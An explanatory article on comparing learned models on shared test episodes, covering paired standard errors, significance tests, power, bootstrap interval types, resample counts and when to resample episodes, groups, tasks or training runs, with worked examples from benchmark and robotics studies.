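# Comparing learned models on the same test episodes: paired bootstrap intervals, significance tests and multiple comparisons

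## The question, the data and the basic terms

In model comparison, an evaluator runs two or more learned models on the same test cases and decides which one performs better. A learned model, such as an image classifier, a language model or a robot controller, is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers compare models to decide which one to release, researchers to show that a new method improves on an old one, and buyers to choose a product. One model nearly always scores higher, if only slightly, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the particular cases in the test.

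An episode is one test case on which a model runs and gets a score. It can be a question, a robot trial, a game or a task instance. Suppose an evaluator has two agents, A and B (an agent is a model that takes actions to finish a task), and lets each of them attempt the same 200 episodes. Every attempt ends in success or failure, so each episode falls into one of four groups:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
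|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 110 | 34 | 144 |
| A fails | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

A succeeds on 144 episodes (72%) and B on 128 (64%), so A leads by 8 percentage points. The agents get the same result on 148 episodes. The whole gap comes from the other 52, where only A succeeds on 34 and only B succeeds on 18.

### Why another 200 episodes would give another gap

The 200 episodes are a sample, the cases that the evaluator ran. The population is every case that the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, for instance every task of this sort that users might give the agents. The true gap between A and B is the gap over the whole population, and nobody can observe it without running every case. The evaluator sees only the gap in one sample, which depends partly on chance. If the test had happened to contain four more episodes that only B can do and four fewer that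 only A can do, the split for the same two agents would have been 30 to 22 and the gap 4 points instead of 8.

Chance also affects results because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can pass an episode on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), researchers drew on their study of 14 leading models, in which they ran every task five times. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

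How much of this chance matters depends on which population the evaluator wants to measure. A benchmark is a fixed, usually published set of test cases with a scoring rule. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 episodes, and each agent behaves the same way on every run, the gap is exactly 8 points and there is nothing left to estimate. But most people who run a test want to know about cases outside it. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must account for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

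The usual formulas assume that the sample is drawn at random from the population, but often it isn't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their test items, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. Standard errors and intervals account for chance variation between random samples, but not for a biased choice of episodes, which would favour the same agent every time.

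### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically moves from one sample to the next. For the example, give each episode a paired difference, which is A's score minus B's score on that episode: +1 where only A succeeds, −1 where only B succeeds, 0 where they tie. The mean of the 200 differences is the 8-point gap, or 0.08. Their standard deviation *s*, the typical distance of a single difference from that mean, is about 0.50. The standard error of the mean is then

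SE = *s* / √*n* = 0.50 / √200 ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points. If the true gap were 8 points and many evaluators each drew their own 200 episodes, about two thirds of them would see a gap between 4.4 and 11.6 points, and one or two in a hundred would see B level with A or ahead. Because *n* sits under a square root, an evaluator who wants to halve the standard error needs four times as many episodes, here 800.

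A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap. In the example, a 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The "95%" describes the method that produced the range. If a hundred evaluators each drew a fresh sample of 200 episodes and computed an interval the same way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true gap. Statisticians call this long-run share the method's coverage.

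The true gap is a fixed number that this particular interval either contains or doesn't, so the definition does not support reading the figure as a 95% chance that the true gap lies between 1 and 15 points. Bayesian statisticians do make probability statements about the true value, but they need a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believed before seeing the data. The interval also doesn't predict where the observed gap will fall in 95% of repeat studies. It comes from one sample, and if that sample was an unlucky one, most of the gaps observed in repeat studies will fall outside it.

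### Null hypothesis, p-value, false positive and power

In a significance test, the evaluator assumes that the true gap is zero and asks how surprising the data would then be. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. It implies that episodes only A can do are exactly as common in the population as episodes only B can do.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In the example, the null hypothesis implies that each of the 52 episodes on which the agents disagreed was equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The observed split was 34 to 18. Fifty-two fair tosses produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.036. The calculation counts both directions because the evaluator had no reason beforehand to rule out a win for B. The p-value is not the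 probability that the agents are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

By convention, many researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. An evaluator who follows this rule will sometimes declare a difference between two equally good agents, which is a false positive, or type I error. The threshold sets the rate of these errors, so among a hundred pairs of equally good agents, about five would look significantly different.

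An evaluator can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that a study of a given size detects a true difference of a given size. With 200 episodes and a standard error of 3.6 points, the observed gap has to reach about 7 points (roughly two standard errors) before the evaluator declares a difference. If the true gap were 8 points, only about 61% of observed gaps would reach that threshold, so nearly four studies in ten would miss the difference. If the true gap were 4 points, and the agents still disagreed on about a quarter of the episodes, power would drop to about 20%. The fifth of evaluators who did detect a difference would all report a gap of at least 7 points, nearly twice the true one.

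Researchers often plan for 80% power, which on the same assumptions takes about 310 episodes to detect a true gap of 8 points and nearly 1,300 to detect a gap of 4. A non-significant result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

### Three questions a comparison may answer

All of these calculations treat the choice of episodes as the source of randomness. Whether that is right depends on the evaluator's question. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich classified the possible questions in 1998, and *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) condenses them to three.

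One kind of comparison is between predictors on a single task. A predictor is a model that has finished training and gives an output for each input. Williams's example is a program that classifies red blood cells as infected with malaria parasites or not. If clinics everywhere will use the same finished classifier, it makes sense to compare the finished classifiers, and the randomness in the comparison comes from the test cases.

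Another is the comparison of learning algorithms on a single task. A learning algorithm is a procedure that builds a predictor from training data. Different training data produces a different predictor, which may score higher or lower, so to compare two algorithms the evaluator has to train each one several times, ideally on separate training sets drawn from the same source, and look at how the results vary. Williams points out that this is hard with limited real-world data, because splitting the data into several independent sets leaves each one small. He also finds that machine learning researchers take up this question much less often.

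An evaluator who claims that a method is good in general needs to compare learning algorithms across multiple tasks. The tasks are then the sample. Williams mentions a collection of 54 datasets that other researchers used for such a comparison. The evaluator hopes to generalize to tasks outside the collection, so for this purpose the 54 tasks matter more than the thousands of test cases inside them.

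Williams puts the distinction in terms of fixed and random factors. A fixed factor is one whose specific values interest the experimenter, such as which of two models is running. A random factor has values drawn at random from a large set, and the experimenter wants to generalize beyond those values. The main random factor is the test case when comparing finished models, the training set when comparing learning algorithms, and the task when making general claims about methods. In every case the evaluator has to compare the difference between the models with the variation that the random factors produce.

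The 200-episode example compares two finished models on a single task, so it supports conclusions only about how agents A and B would do on more episodes of the same kind. Suppose A came from a new training method and B from an old one. The data would not show that the new method is better, because another training run of the old method, from different random starting values, might have produced an agent that scores 70%. Running 200,000 episodes would measure the gap between these two agents almost exactly, but the evaluator would still have only one training run per method.

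### How often researchers report any statistics

Most published comparisons of language models report none of these quantities. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, "let alone the correct statistics". This matches the review by Bean and colleagues, who found that 16.0% of 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

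The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that did not fit the criteria, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand. The figure therefore describes practice up to 2024 at peer-reviewed conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. It also covers only papers that introduce a benchmark. Papers that test a new model on existing benchmarks may do better or worse.

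Two of the reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, but a great many papers would have to be miscoded to turn 16% into a majority.

The category is also broad. Bean and colleagues include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it reports results over several runs with standard deviations. These show how much the models vary from run to run, but not how the comparison would have come out with other problems. The share of papers with an interval or a test on the difference between two models is probably lower than 16%.

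Williams reports something similar from his own reviewing. Of five papers he recently reviewed for a top conference, one compared models satisfactorily. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns whether the treatment was adequate, which is a stricter standard than whether a paper reported any statistics.

### What the NIST draft asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with automatically scored benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the accompanying announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and the main audience is technical staff at organizations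 that develop, deploy or test AI systems. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March.

The last part bears on comparisons. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), an article in the trade outlet Executive Gov, reported that CAISI recommends confidence intervals or standard errors so that readers do not take benchmark scores as absolute measures. CAISI also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to stretch a result beyond what the benchmark covers. The Princeton University researchers, who commented on the draft practice by practice, add that CAISI names two sources of variation for the analysis: the random sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. Chance enters the 200-episode example in the same two ways.

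CAISI also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results (the score on each episode) alongside the totals. This may be the most useful request in the draft for comparing two models. A reader who sees only "72% against 64% on 200 episodes" cannot rebuild the table of four counts. With those scores, the agents could disagree on as few as 16 episodes or as many as 128, and the standard error of the gap depends on that number.

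The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026 as a guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* refers readers to the draft of NIST AI 800-2 throughout. It notes that the number of test items affects statistical power and that evaluators can check this with a power analysis before they start. It does not cover how to interpret results.

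Arawjo thinks calls like these are necessary but often don't recommend methods, so practitioners who want to comply have to choose one themselves. The choice matters most with small test sets, where he found that some common methods, including the bootstrap, can give badly calibrated intervals.

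## Pairing the scores and computing the bootstrap interval

Pairing the two agents' scores on the same 200 episodes gives a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.0 for the 8-point gap. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and treats the scores as coming from separate sets of 200 episodes, the gap is the same, but the standard error rises to 4.6 points and the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 17.1, which includes zero.

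### Why pairing narrows the interval

Let A and B stand for the two agents' scores on one randomly chosen episode, and μ_A and μ_B for their true averages. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean (the square of the standard deviation). For the paired difference,

Var(A − B) = E[((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))²]

= E[(A − μ_A)²] + E[(B − μ_B)²] − 2 E[(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)]

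= Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where E means the average over the population. The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the agents tend to do well on the same episodes and badly on the same episodes.

For scores of 0 or 1, the variance is the success rate times the failure rate. The covariance is the share of episodes that both agents solve, minus the share that both would solve if their results were unrelated. In the example:

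- Var(A) = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016
- Var(B) = 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304
- Cov(A, B) = 0.55 − 0.72 × 0.64 = 0.0892

Without pairing, the variance of the gap is (0.2016 + 0.2304) / 200, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.6 points. With pairing, the evaluator subtracts twice the covariance from that sum, which reduces the variance to 0.2536 / 200 and the standard error to 3.6 points. To reach the same precision with separate episodes, each agent would need about 340 episodes, for a total of 680 runs instead of 400.

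The covariance is positive because some episodes are hard for every model. Williams shows this with a standard statistical model in which a score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the learned model, an effect of the episode and noise. Subtracting one learned model's score from the other's on the same episode cancels the overall mean and the episode effect, leaving the difference between the two models' effects, plus noise. Williams contrasts this with medical trials, where researchers can often give each patient only one of two drugs and so cannot subtract out how ill the patient was. An evaluator can give the same test episode to any number of models.

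How much pairing helps depends on how often the agents disagree, and the success rates do not determine that. With 144 successes for A and 128 for B, the same 8-point gap could come with any of these intervals:

| Episodes on which the agents disagree | Correlation between their scores | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the minimum) | 0.83 | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| 52 (the example) | 0.41 | 1.0 to 15.0 |
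| 88 | 0.00 | −1.1 to 17.1 |
| 128 (the maximum) | −0.47 | −3.0 to 19.0 |

### Why overlapping error bars do not settle the comparison

In the example, the paired interval for the difference between A and B excludes zero, even though their separate 95% intervals overlap by almost 5 points (65.8% to 78.2% for A and 57.3% to 70.7% for B). Papers and leaderboards often give each model's score its own error bar, and a reader who compares these bars by eye might conclude that chance could explain the gap.

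The overlap rule is too strict for two reasons. First, the bars separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of the two margins, 6.2 + 6.7 = 12.9 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the gap between two unrelated samples is √(6.2² + 6.7²) = 9.1 points. Second, separate bars ignore the covariance between the two agents' scores, and accounting for it reduces the margin to 7.0 points. If the agents disagree about as often as they do here, the overlap rule misses every gap between 7.0 and 12.9 points.

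The rule works in one direction. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the interval for the gap excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. Even this fails for bars that show one standard error, which are also common. In the example, those bars stop overlapping once the gap passes 6.6 points, when the paired interval still includes zero.

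Williams points out that the NeurIPS author checklist mainly covers error bars for each algorithm, which don't account for pairing. Authors comparing two models should report the difference between the models' scores with its own interval, whether or not they also plot the separate error bars.

### When pairing gains little or misleads

If two models' successes and failures are unrelated across episodes, the covariance is near zero and the paired interval is about as wide as the unpaired one. The covariance can also be negative, for example if A is good at coding tasks and bad at web browsing while B is the reverse. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but the evaluator should still report it, because the scores are paired and the unpaired formula would understate the uncertainty.

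Pairing mattered in one comparison in *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) and made almost no difference in another. The paper's method uses policies that turn random noise into robot motions. It simulates many candidate motions before the robot moves and picks one that makes progress on the task. In the first comparison, a robot arm had to put two nuts on two pegs from 400 starting positions. One version of the method succeeded 355 times and a reference version 338 times, a gap of 4.25 percentage points. The unpaired interval for this gap, computed from the totals alone, runs from about −0.5 to 9.0 points. The paired interval excluded zero because the two versions often failed from the same starting positions.

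Another experiment compared ways of searching for a good motion on PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From 200 starting positions, the paper's own search succeeded 173 times and a rival search 158 times, and the paired interval for this 7.5-point gap included zero. With those totals, the interval could include zero only if both searches failed from the same starting position in about seven cases or fewer. If their failures were unrelated, they would share five or six, so pairing the episodes barely narrowed the interval. The versions in the nut experiment differed only in how they judged a motion, whereas here the search procedure itself differed, which may be why the failures overlapped so little.

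Pairing can also fail without the evaluator noticing. Simulators and games often use a random seed, a number that starts a random number generator, so that the same program with the same seed makes the same random choices. If an evaluator runs both models on seeds 1 to 200 and pairs the episodes by seed, some pairs may have different starting scenes. This can happen if one model's program draws extra random numbers before the simulator places the objects, or runs on a different software version.

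A mistake like this doesn't usually make the interval too narrow, because the calculation uses the covariance actually present in the scores, which will be close to zero. But it can lead the evaluator to plan too few episodes. An evaluator who expects the example's correlation of 0.41 would plan about 310 episodes to have 80% power for a true gap of 8 points, but without the correlation it takes about 530. The evaluator might also read the 34 episodes that only A solved as tasks that B can't do, although B was never tested on the same scenes.

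It is safer to save the starting states and load them for both models, or at least to compare the logged states afterwards. Paiola and colleagues report that their matched episodes share the environment's starting state, the random seeds of the environment and of the policy, and the first noise sample that the policy turns into a motion. Readers need a list like this to know what "the same episode" means.

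### Efron's idea: let the sample stand in for the population

For a difference between two averages, the formula above is enough. Many comparisons use scores for which no simple formula exists, and for those evaluators mostly use the bootstrap. Bradley Efron introduced it in a 1977 lecture, published as *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979). The paper starts from the general problem of estimating, from one random sample of an unknown population, how a quantity computed from such samples varies from one sample to the next.

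The evaluator can't draw thousands of new sets of 200 episodes from the population to see how the gap varies. Efron's solution has three steps:

1. Build a stand-in population out of the sample, giving each of the *n* observations the same probability, 1/*n*.
2. Draw a new sample of size *n* from this stand-in, with replacement, so that the same observation can come up several times.
3. Use the way the quantity varies across such resamples as an estimate of how it varies across real samples.

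The true gap in the stand-in population is known to be 8 points, the gap in the original 200 episodes. The evaluator can therefore measure how far the resampled gaps fall from it, and assume that the observed gap falls about as far from the unknown true gap in the real population. Efron argues that the answer would be exactly right if the real population were identical to the sample. The sample sits in the middle of the range of populations that could plausibly have produced it, so a method that is exactly right for the sample should be nearly right for populations close to it.

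His simplest example is a quantity that is always 0 or 1, such as an agent's success on an episode. The bootstrap needs no simulation in this case, because algebra gives the variance of the success rate across resamples as *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed success rate. This is the textbook formula, and it gives a standard error of 3.2 points for agent A. The same algebra on the 200 paired differences gives 3.6 points, the paired standard error found above. Since the bootstrap agrees with the ordinary formula for averages, the formula can be used to check bootstrap code.

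The bootstrap's advantage appears with less convenient quantities, such as the median. The older method, the jackknife, recomputes a quantity with each observation left out in turn. Efron showed that in large samples the jackknife's estimate of the median's variance is on average twice the correct value, and that it remains erratic even as the sample grows. The bootstrap estimate approaches the correct value. In a small simulation with samples of only 13 values, the true average error of the median was 0.95 (in units of the population's standard deviation). Over 200 trials, the bootstrap's estimates of this error averaged 1.01, though single estimates typically differed from that average by about 0.3.

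Efron relied more on examples than on general theory and did not claim that the bootstrap works equally well for every quantity. Efron and Gong (1983) described the broader theme as "the substitution of raw computing power for theoretical analysis". They noted that a good analysis based on a specific distribution can be far more efficient when its assumptions hold.

### The paired bootstrap step by step

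To apply the idea to two models, the evaluator resamples episodes and keeps both models' scores on each episode together:

```
score_A, score_B = 200 scores each, in the same episode order
observed = mean(score_A) - mean(score_B)               # 0.08

repeat 10,000 times:
    idx = 200 random episode numbers from 1 to 200, repeats allowed
    gap = mean(score_A[idx]) - mean(score_B[idx])      # same idx for both
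    store gap

lower = 2.5th percentile of the stored gaps            # 0.01
upper = 97.5th percentile of the stored gaps           # 0.15
```

A resample might begin with episodes 17, 142, 17 and 63. If A solved episode 17 and B did not, that result counts twice. On average, a resample leaves out about 73 of the 200 episodes and repeats some of the others. One resample might contain 30 episodes that only A solved and 21 that only B solved, for a gap of 4.5 points. Another might have 39 and 15, for a gap of 12. After 10,000 rounds, the stored gaps form a histogram centred near 8, and the middle 95% of them run from 1.0 to 15.0.

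The line that applies the same `idx` to both models pairs their scores. If the code drew separate episode numbers for A and B, it would still run and give a plausible result, but the interval would be about −1 to 17 because the calculation would ignore the covariance. An easy way to make this mistake is to call a ready-made bootstrap function on each model separately and subtract the results.

When the score is an average, the evaluator can also compute the 200 paired differences once and resample those, which gives the same gaps with less computation. This doesn't work for metrics that must be computed from each model's full set of results.

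### Four ways to turn resamples into an interval

The endpoints of the percentile interval, the simplest of several types, are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled gaps. In the formulas below, *g* is the observed gap and G(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of the resampled gaps fall.

**Percentile interval:** from G(0.025) to G(0.975).

The percentile interval follows the shape of the histogram, so it can extend further on one side of the observed gap than on the other. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is always symmetric.

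**Basic interval:** from 2*g* − G(0.975) to 2*g* − G(0.025).

The basic interval is based on a more literal comparison between resamples and samples, in which the resampled gap minus the observed gap approximates the observed gap minus the true gap. If the observed gap is 8 points and resampled gaps rarely exceed it by more than 7, then the observed gap probably doesn't exceed the true gap by more than 7 either, so the true gap is probably at least 8 − 7 = 1 point. The University of Idaho's *The Percentile, Residual, and BCA methods for Bootstrap confidence intervals* calls this the residual method.

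With a symmetric histogram the percentile and basic intervals are the same, and in the example both run from 1.0 to 15.0. With a skewed histogram, they extend farther on opposite sides of the observed gap. If the middle 95% of resampled gaps ran from 2 to 20 around an observed gap of 8, the percentile interval would be 2 to 20 and the basic interval −4 to 14. A large difference between the two means that the histogram is skewed and that the choice of method matters.

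**BCa interval:** from G(α₁) to G(α₂), where

α₁ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

α₂ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps −1.96 to 0.025 and 1.96 to 0.975. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns those two numbers and the BCa interval is the percentile interval. Otherwise it picks different percentiles from the same histogram. *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs* (Efron and Narasimhan, 2021) lists three repairs that BCa makes to the usual formula. Like the percentile interval, BCa reads its limits off the histogram instead of assuming a normal curve. It also corrects for bias through z₀ and for a changing standard error through a.

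The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled gaps that fall below the observed one:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled gaps below *g*).

If this share is one half, z₀ is zero. If it is larger, resampled values tend to be too low. This suggests that the original estimate is also too low, so the formula moves both limits up.

The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. A common estimate leaves out one episode at a time. Write *g*₍₋ᵢ₎ for the gap without episode *i* and *ḡ* for the average of these 200 values. The formula, as *Assessing equivalent and inverse change in genes between diverse experiments*, a genetics paper, gives it, is

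a = Σ(*ḡ* − *g*₍₋ᵢ₎)³ / ( 6 [Σ(*ḡ* − *g*₍₋ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2) ).

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) shows how much these corrections can matter. Its data are immune cell counts for 20 HIV-positive patients before and after a year of treatment. The estimated variance in the direction in which the data varied most was 1.68. Of 2,000 resamples drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the data, 1,179 gave a lower value, so z₀ was 0.226. The acceleration was 0.105. For a 90% interval, BCa therefore used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles of the resampled estimates instead of the 5th and 95th. The BCa interval ran from 1.10 to 3.18, against 0.80 to 2.55 for the usual formula.

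In the 200-episode example, both BCa corrections should be almost zero, but ties can distort the bias correction, z₀. The gap can only change in steps of half a point, and about 5.6% of resamples give a gap of exactly 8, while 47.3% give a smaller one. Counting only the smaller gaps makes z₀ about −0.07 and shifts the interval to roughly 0.5 to 14.5. MedCalc, a statistics program, also counts half of the ties, which raises the share to 50% and brings z₀ to nearly zero and the interval back to 1.0 to 15.0. Success-or-failure scores always produce ties, so an evaluator who uses BCa on them should check how the software counts ties.

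**Studentized interval (also called bootstrap-t):** from *g* − SE × T(0.975) to *g* − SE × T(0.025).

For each resample, the evaluator computes the gap *g*\* and its standard error SE\* from that resample, and stores T\* = (*g*\* − *g*) / SE\*. T(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of these ratios fall. The interval uses these values, which come from the data, in place of the fixed 1.96 in the usual formula. Efron suggested in 1979 that a quantity divided by its standard error should bootstrap better than the raw quantity. In the example, the interval is again within about a tenth of a point of 1.0 to 15.0.

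The studentized interval takes little computing for a difference between averages, because one line of code gives the standard error of each resample. For most other metrics, the evaluator has to estimate a standard error inside every resample, which multiplies the computing time. DiCiccio and Efron also warn that the method can be numerically unstable and give very long intervals, especially when the evaluator resamples the data directly, as here. By their rule of thumb, BCa has the opposite fault, and its intervals stay too close to those from the usual formula.

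DiCiccio and Efron prove that the error at each end of BCa and studentized intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, compared with 1/√*n* for the usual formula. They note that with direct resampling the gains in small samples have been less striking than the theory suggests. These rates don't determine how close each type of interval comes to 95% coverage on small test sets.

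All four types give almost the same result for a gap in success rates on 200 episodes, so the percentile interval is a reasonable default there. BCa is worth the extra code when the histogram is lopsided or its middle is clearly off the observed value. The evaluator should name the type used, because "bootstrap interval" alone could mean any of the four.

### How many resamples to draw

Two evaluators with the same data will get slightly different intervals because each draws different random resamples. Drawing more resamples makes this difference smaller, but narrowing the interval requires more test episodes, because resampling adds no information about the models.

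Estimating the limits of an interval takes more resamples than estimating a standard error, because the limits depend on the rare gaps at the edges of the histogram. With 1,000 resamples, only about 25 lie beyond each limit. In the example, the lower limit would come out at 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.0 in about four runs out of ten. With 10,000 resamples, this would happen only once or twice in a hundred runs. A half-point difference rarely matters unless the limit is close to zero and the evaluator's conclusion depends on which side of zero it falls on.

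Published advice on the number of resamples varies. DiCiccio and Efron use 2,000, which they consider ten times more than a standard error needs but not too many for an interval. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, reports that statisticians consider 1,000 to 5,000 enough for a 95% interval, and used 10,000 himself. Much of the older advice dates from when computers were slower. For 200 episodes, 10,000 resamples now take about a second, so there is little reason to use fewer.

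BCa intervals may need more resamples on large test sets. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, which describes a tool built on R's standard bootstrap software, warns that the number of resamples must exceed the number of rows of data. By that rule, 10,000 resamples would be too few for a benchmark with 20,000 questions. An evaluator should also fix and report the random seed so that others can reproduce the interval exactly.

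### Metrics that are not averages

The main attraction of the bootstrap is that the same code works for almost any metric. The evaluator only has to replace the two calls to `mean` with another function. Bestgen gives this as the reason to prefer the bootstrap in language processing, where researchers use many metrics whose statistical properties are poorly known. He published a Python module, BootCI, that accepts any metric the user defines.

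The F1 score is a common example. It measures how well a classifier finds the positive cases, such as infected cells:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of positives it finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives it misses. No score for a single case exists whose average is F1, because each case changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The evaluator can't take paired differences episode by episode and has to resample whole rows, each with the correct label and both models' outputs. For every resample, the code counts TP, FP and FN for each model, computes two F1 scores and stores the difference.

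The area under the ROC curve works the same way. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends on every combination of a positive and a negative case. Williams mentions the R function `roc.test`, which compares two such areas with bootstrap resamples. He also notes that the organizers of PASCAL VOC, an image recognition contest, used the bootstrap to compare average precision, which is also computed from the whole test set at once.

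When positives are rare, some resamples may contain none, which leaves the area undefined. With 3 positives among 200 cases, this happens in about 5% of resamples. The evaluator can avoid the problem by resampling positives and negatives separately, which keeps their numbers fixed. But an interval based on only three positives is still not very reliable.

Bestgen applied the method to a correlation coefficient. He removed one component at a time from a system that rates the intensity of emotion in tweets. Without one of them, the correlation between the system's ratings and the reference ratings for joy fell from 0.80 to 0.71. He repeated the comparison 20 times with different splits of the data, and every 95% interval for the drop was entirely above 0.06. In three of his six comparisons, the intervals showed differences too small to matter, even when a significance test on the same split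 found them significant.

Paiola and colleagues needed intervals for averages over the worst episodes. A robot that usually does well but sometimes fails badly can have the same average score as one that is consistently mediocre, so they measured the mean final score over the worst 10% of episodes. To measure lost progress, they also took the largest drop in score below an earlier peak in each episode and averaged it over the 10% of episodes with the largest drops.

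They drew 4,000 resamples of 400 episode numbers and applied the same numbers to both configurations, as in the pseudocode. In each resample they found the worst 10% of episodes separately for each configuration, because an episode can be among the worst for one and ordinary for the other. They then averaged each group's scores and took the difference. If an evaluator picked the 40 worst episodes once from the original data and resampled only those, the interval would not include the uncertainty about which episodes belong to the worst 10%.

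On PushT, they compared a version that judges a motion only by where it ends with one that also limits how much progress the robot may lose on the way. The limit lowered the average drop in the worst 10% of episodes from 62.8 to 52.3 points, and the paired interval for this difference excluded zero. Success was 84.8% with the limit and 86.8% without it, and the interval for that difference included zero. The comparison of search methods was similar. Their search had a success rate 4 points higher than a simpler one that draws 200 candidates and keeps the best, but the interval included zero. Its mean score over the worst 10% of episodes was 0.877, compared with 0.768 for the simpler search, and that interval excluded zero.

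Worst-episode averages use only a small fraction of the episodes. With 400 episodes, the worst 10% is 40 episodes and the worst 1% is 4, which Paiola and colleagues considered too few to rank their configurations. Resampling also introduces a bias, because the worst tenth of a resample tends to be slightly less bad than the worst tenth of the original data. Much of this bias cancels in the difference between two models, but some remains if one model's bad episodes are much worse than the other's. Paiola and colleagues used percentile intervals, which don't correct for this bias, so a BCa interval would be a sensible check.

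## Choosing what to resample: episodes, groups of episodes, tasks or training runs

The bootstrap code for the 200-episode example resamples single episodes, which treats them as independent. In many test sets they aren't. For example, ten questions about the same passage tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together. Results from 200 episodes run on one trained model also can't show what a second training run would have produced. In both cases, resampling single episodes gives an interval that looks normal but is too narrow.

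The rule is to resample the units that the claim generalizes over and that are independent of one another. Two units are independent if the models' results on one don't help to predict their results on the other. The right choice depends on the claim as well as on the data:

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| A beats B on new episodes, and the episodes are unrelated | Episodes |
| A beats B on new episodes, but the episodes come in groups | Whole groups |
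| A beats B on new tasks of this sort | Tasks, usually with episodes inside them |
| A's training method beats B's | Training runs |

### Independent episodes

If the evaluator drew each episode separately, the episode is the unit to resample and the paired bootstrap applies unchanged. For a plain average over many such episodes, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the standard-error formula enough without the bootstrap.

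To judge whether episodes are independent, the evaluator has to know how they were run. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) reports tests of several policies on a real humanoid that packs a bottle and a cap into a bag. The robot received five instructions in a row without a scene reset, so a badly placed bottle could spoil the later steps. In familiar scenes, the new policy completed 43 of 45 instructions and one of its rivals completed 40. Those 45 instructions come from nine scenes, and a single bad scene could account for the whole gap.

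### Grouped episodes

For data like these, statisticians use the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw as many groups as the data contain, with replacement.
2. Keep all the episodes of each drawn group, with both models' scores. A group that comes up twice counts twice.
3. Compute the gap over all the episodes in the resample, store it, and repeat.

Williams gives an example in which grouping greatly reduces the sample size. Researchers filmed three mice in their home cage and trained classifiers to decide, for each second of video, whether a given mouse was observable. The test set has 20,343 seconds, but they come from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute snippet. A mouse hidden at one second is usually still hidden at the next, so Williams averaged the scores within each combination and analysed 176 paired differences.

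The mean difference between two of the classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, was only 0.87 standard errors from zero. If all the seconds within a combination had given identical differences, treating the 20,343 seconds as independent would have shrunk the standard error by a factor of √(20,343 / 176) ≈ 10.8 and put the difference about 9 standard errors from zero. Seconds within a combination are not exact copies, so the standard error would have shrunk by less, but probably still by a lot.

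Williams calls the averaging conservative because it ignores any extra information in the separate seconds. For a claim about new videos, though, even 176 units may be too many, because the three mice in a snippet share the same two minutes and one mouse can block the view of another. Resampling the 60 test snippets would be safer.

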